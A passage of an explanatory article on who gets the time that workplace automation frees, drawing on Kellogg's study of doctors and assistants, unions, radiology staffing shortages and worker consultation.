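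The alliance needed several things that many workplaces lack. Managers needed some influence over the doctors, and they had to fear losing the assistants, because they would have had less reason to listen to people who were easy to replace. The software had to be easy to change, and the six teams had to be similar enough to learn from one another. The alliance also took a lot of meetings, and a grant paid for part of the managers' and team leaders' time.

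Kellogg did not measure mental load, so the evidence that the pace was manageable comes from what people said and what Kellogg observed. The assistants also ended up with more kinds of work than they started with, though they gained a limit on new work and were relieved of an old duty to make room for it. Kellogg expected the latest arrangement to create new problems and lead to further rounds of change.

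### Who decides

The time usually goes to whoever can choose the next task. At the technology company, employees were largely free to choose their own tasks, so habits mattered most. Ye proposes that teams pause before major decisions, deal with non-urgent AI output in batches and protect time for talking to one another. These habits are hard to keep up alone because an employee who leaves the evening free may look slow beside colleagues who don't.

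Managers can set targets that fill the freed time before staff decide how to use it. One River doctor wanted to hand routine orders to an assistant to "see another patient that day", because the department was asking doctors to take on more patients. Paying staff by volume has the same effect, even when no manager asks them to do more.

Where there are too few staff, the time that automation frees goes to the backlog. British radiologists can't choose to rest while patients wait for a diagnosis, and 38 per cent of their departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025, twice as many as the year before. Better tools would help these departments catch up, but radiologists would have lighter days only if there were more of them or fewer scans.

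Bargaining can give the freed time to workers who would otherwise have no say in who gets it. Kellogg cites research on Kaiser Permanente, an American health care organization, where union representatives joined the local teams that introduced electronic records. An agreement protected jobs, so staff could suggest improvements without fear of making themselves redundant. Kellogg doubts that bargaining is enough in most workplaces today, because American unions have lost members and doctors can now change the software, and with it other people's work, between negotiations.

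Consulting workers without a union has had mixed results. In a hospital pharmacy that Kellogg describes, pharmacists planned the use of a new robot with the technicians, whose work did not intensify. The pharmacists did not involve the pharmacy assistants in the same way, and the assistants' work became more hectic. But inviting workers to meetings is not always enough. River's assistants attended the doctors' meetings from the start and said nothing until they could speak as a group.
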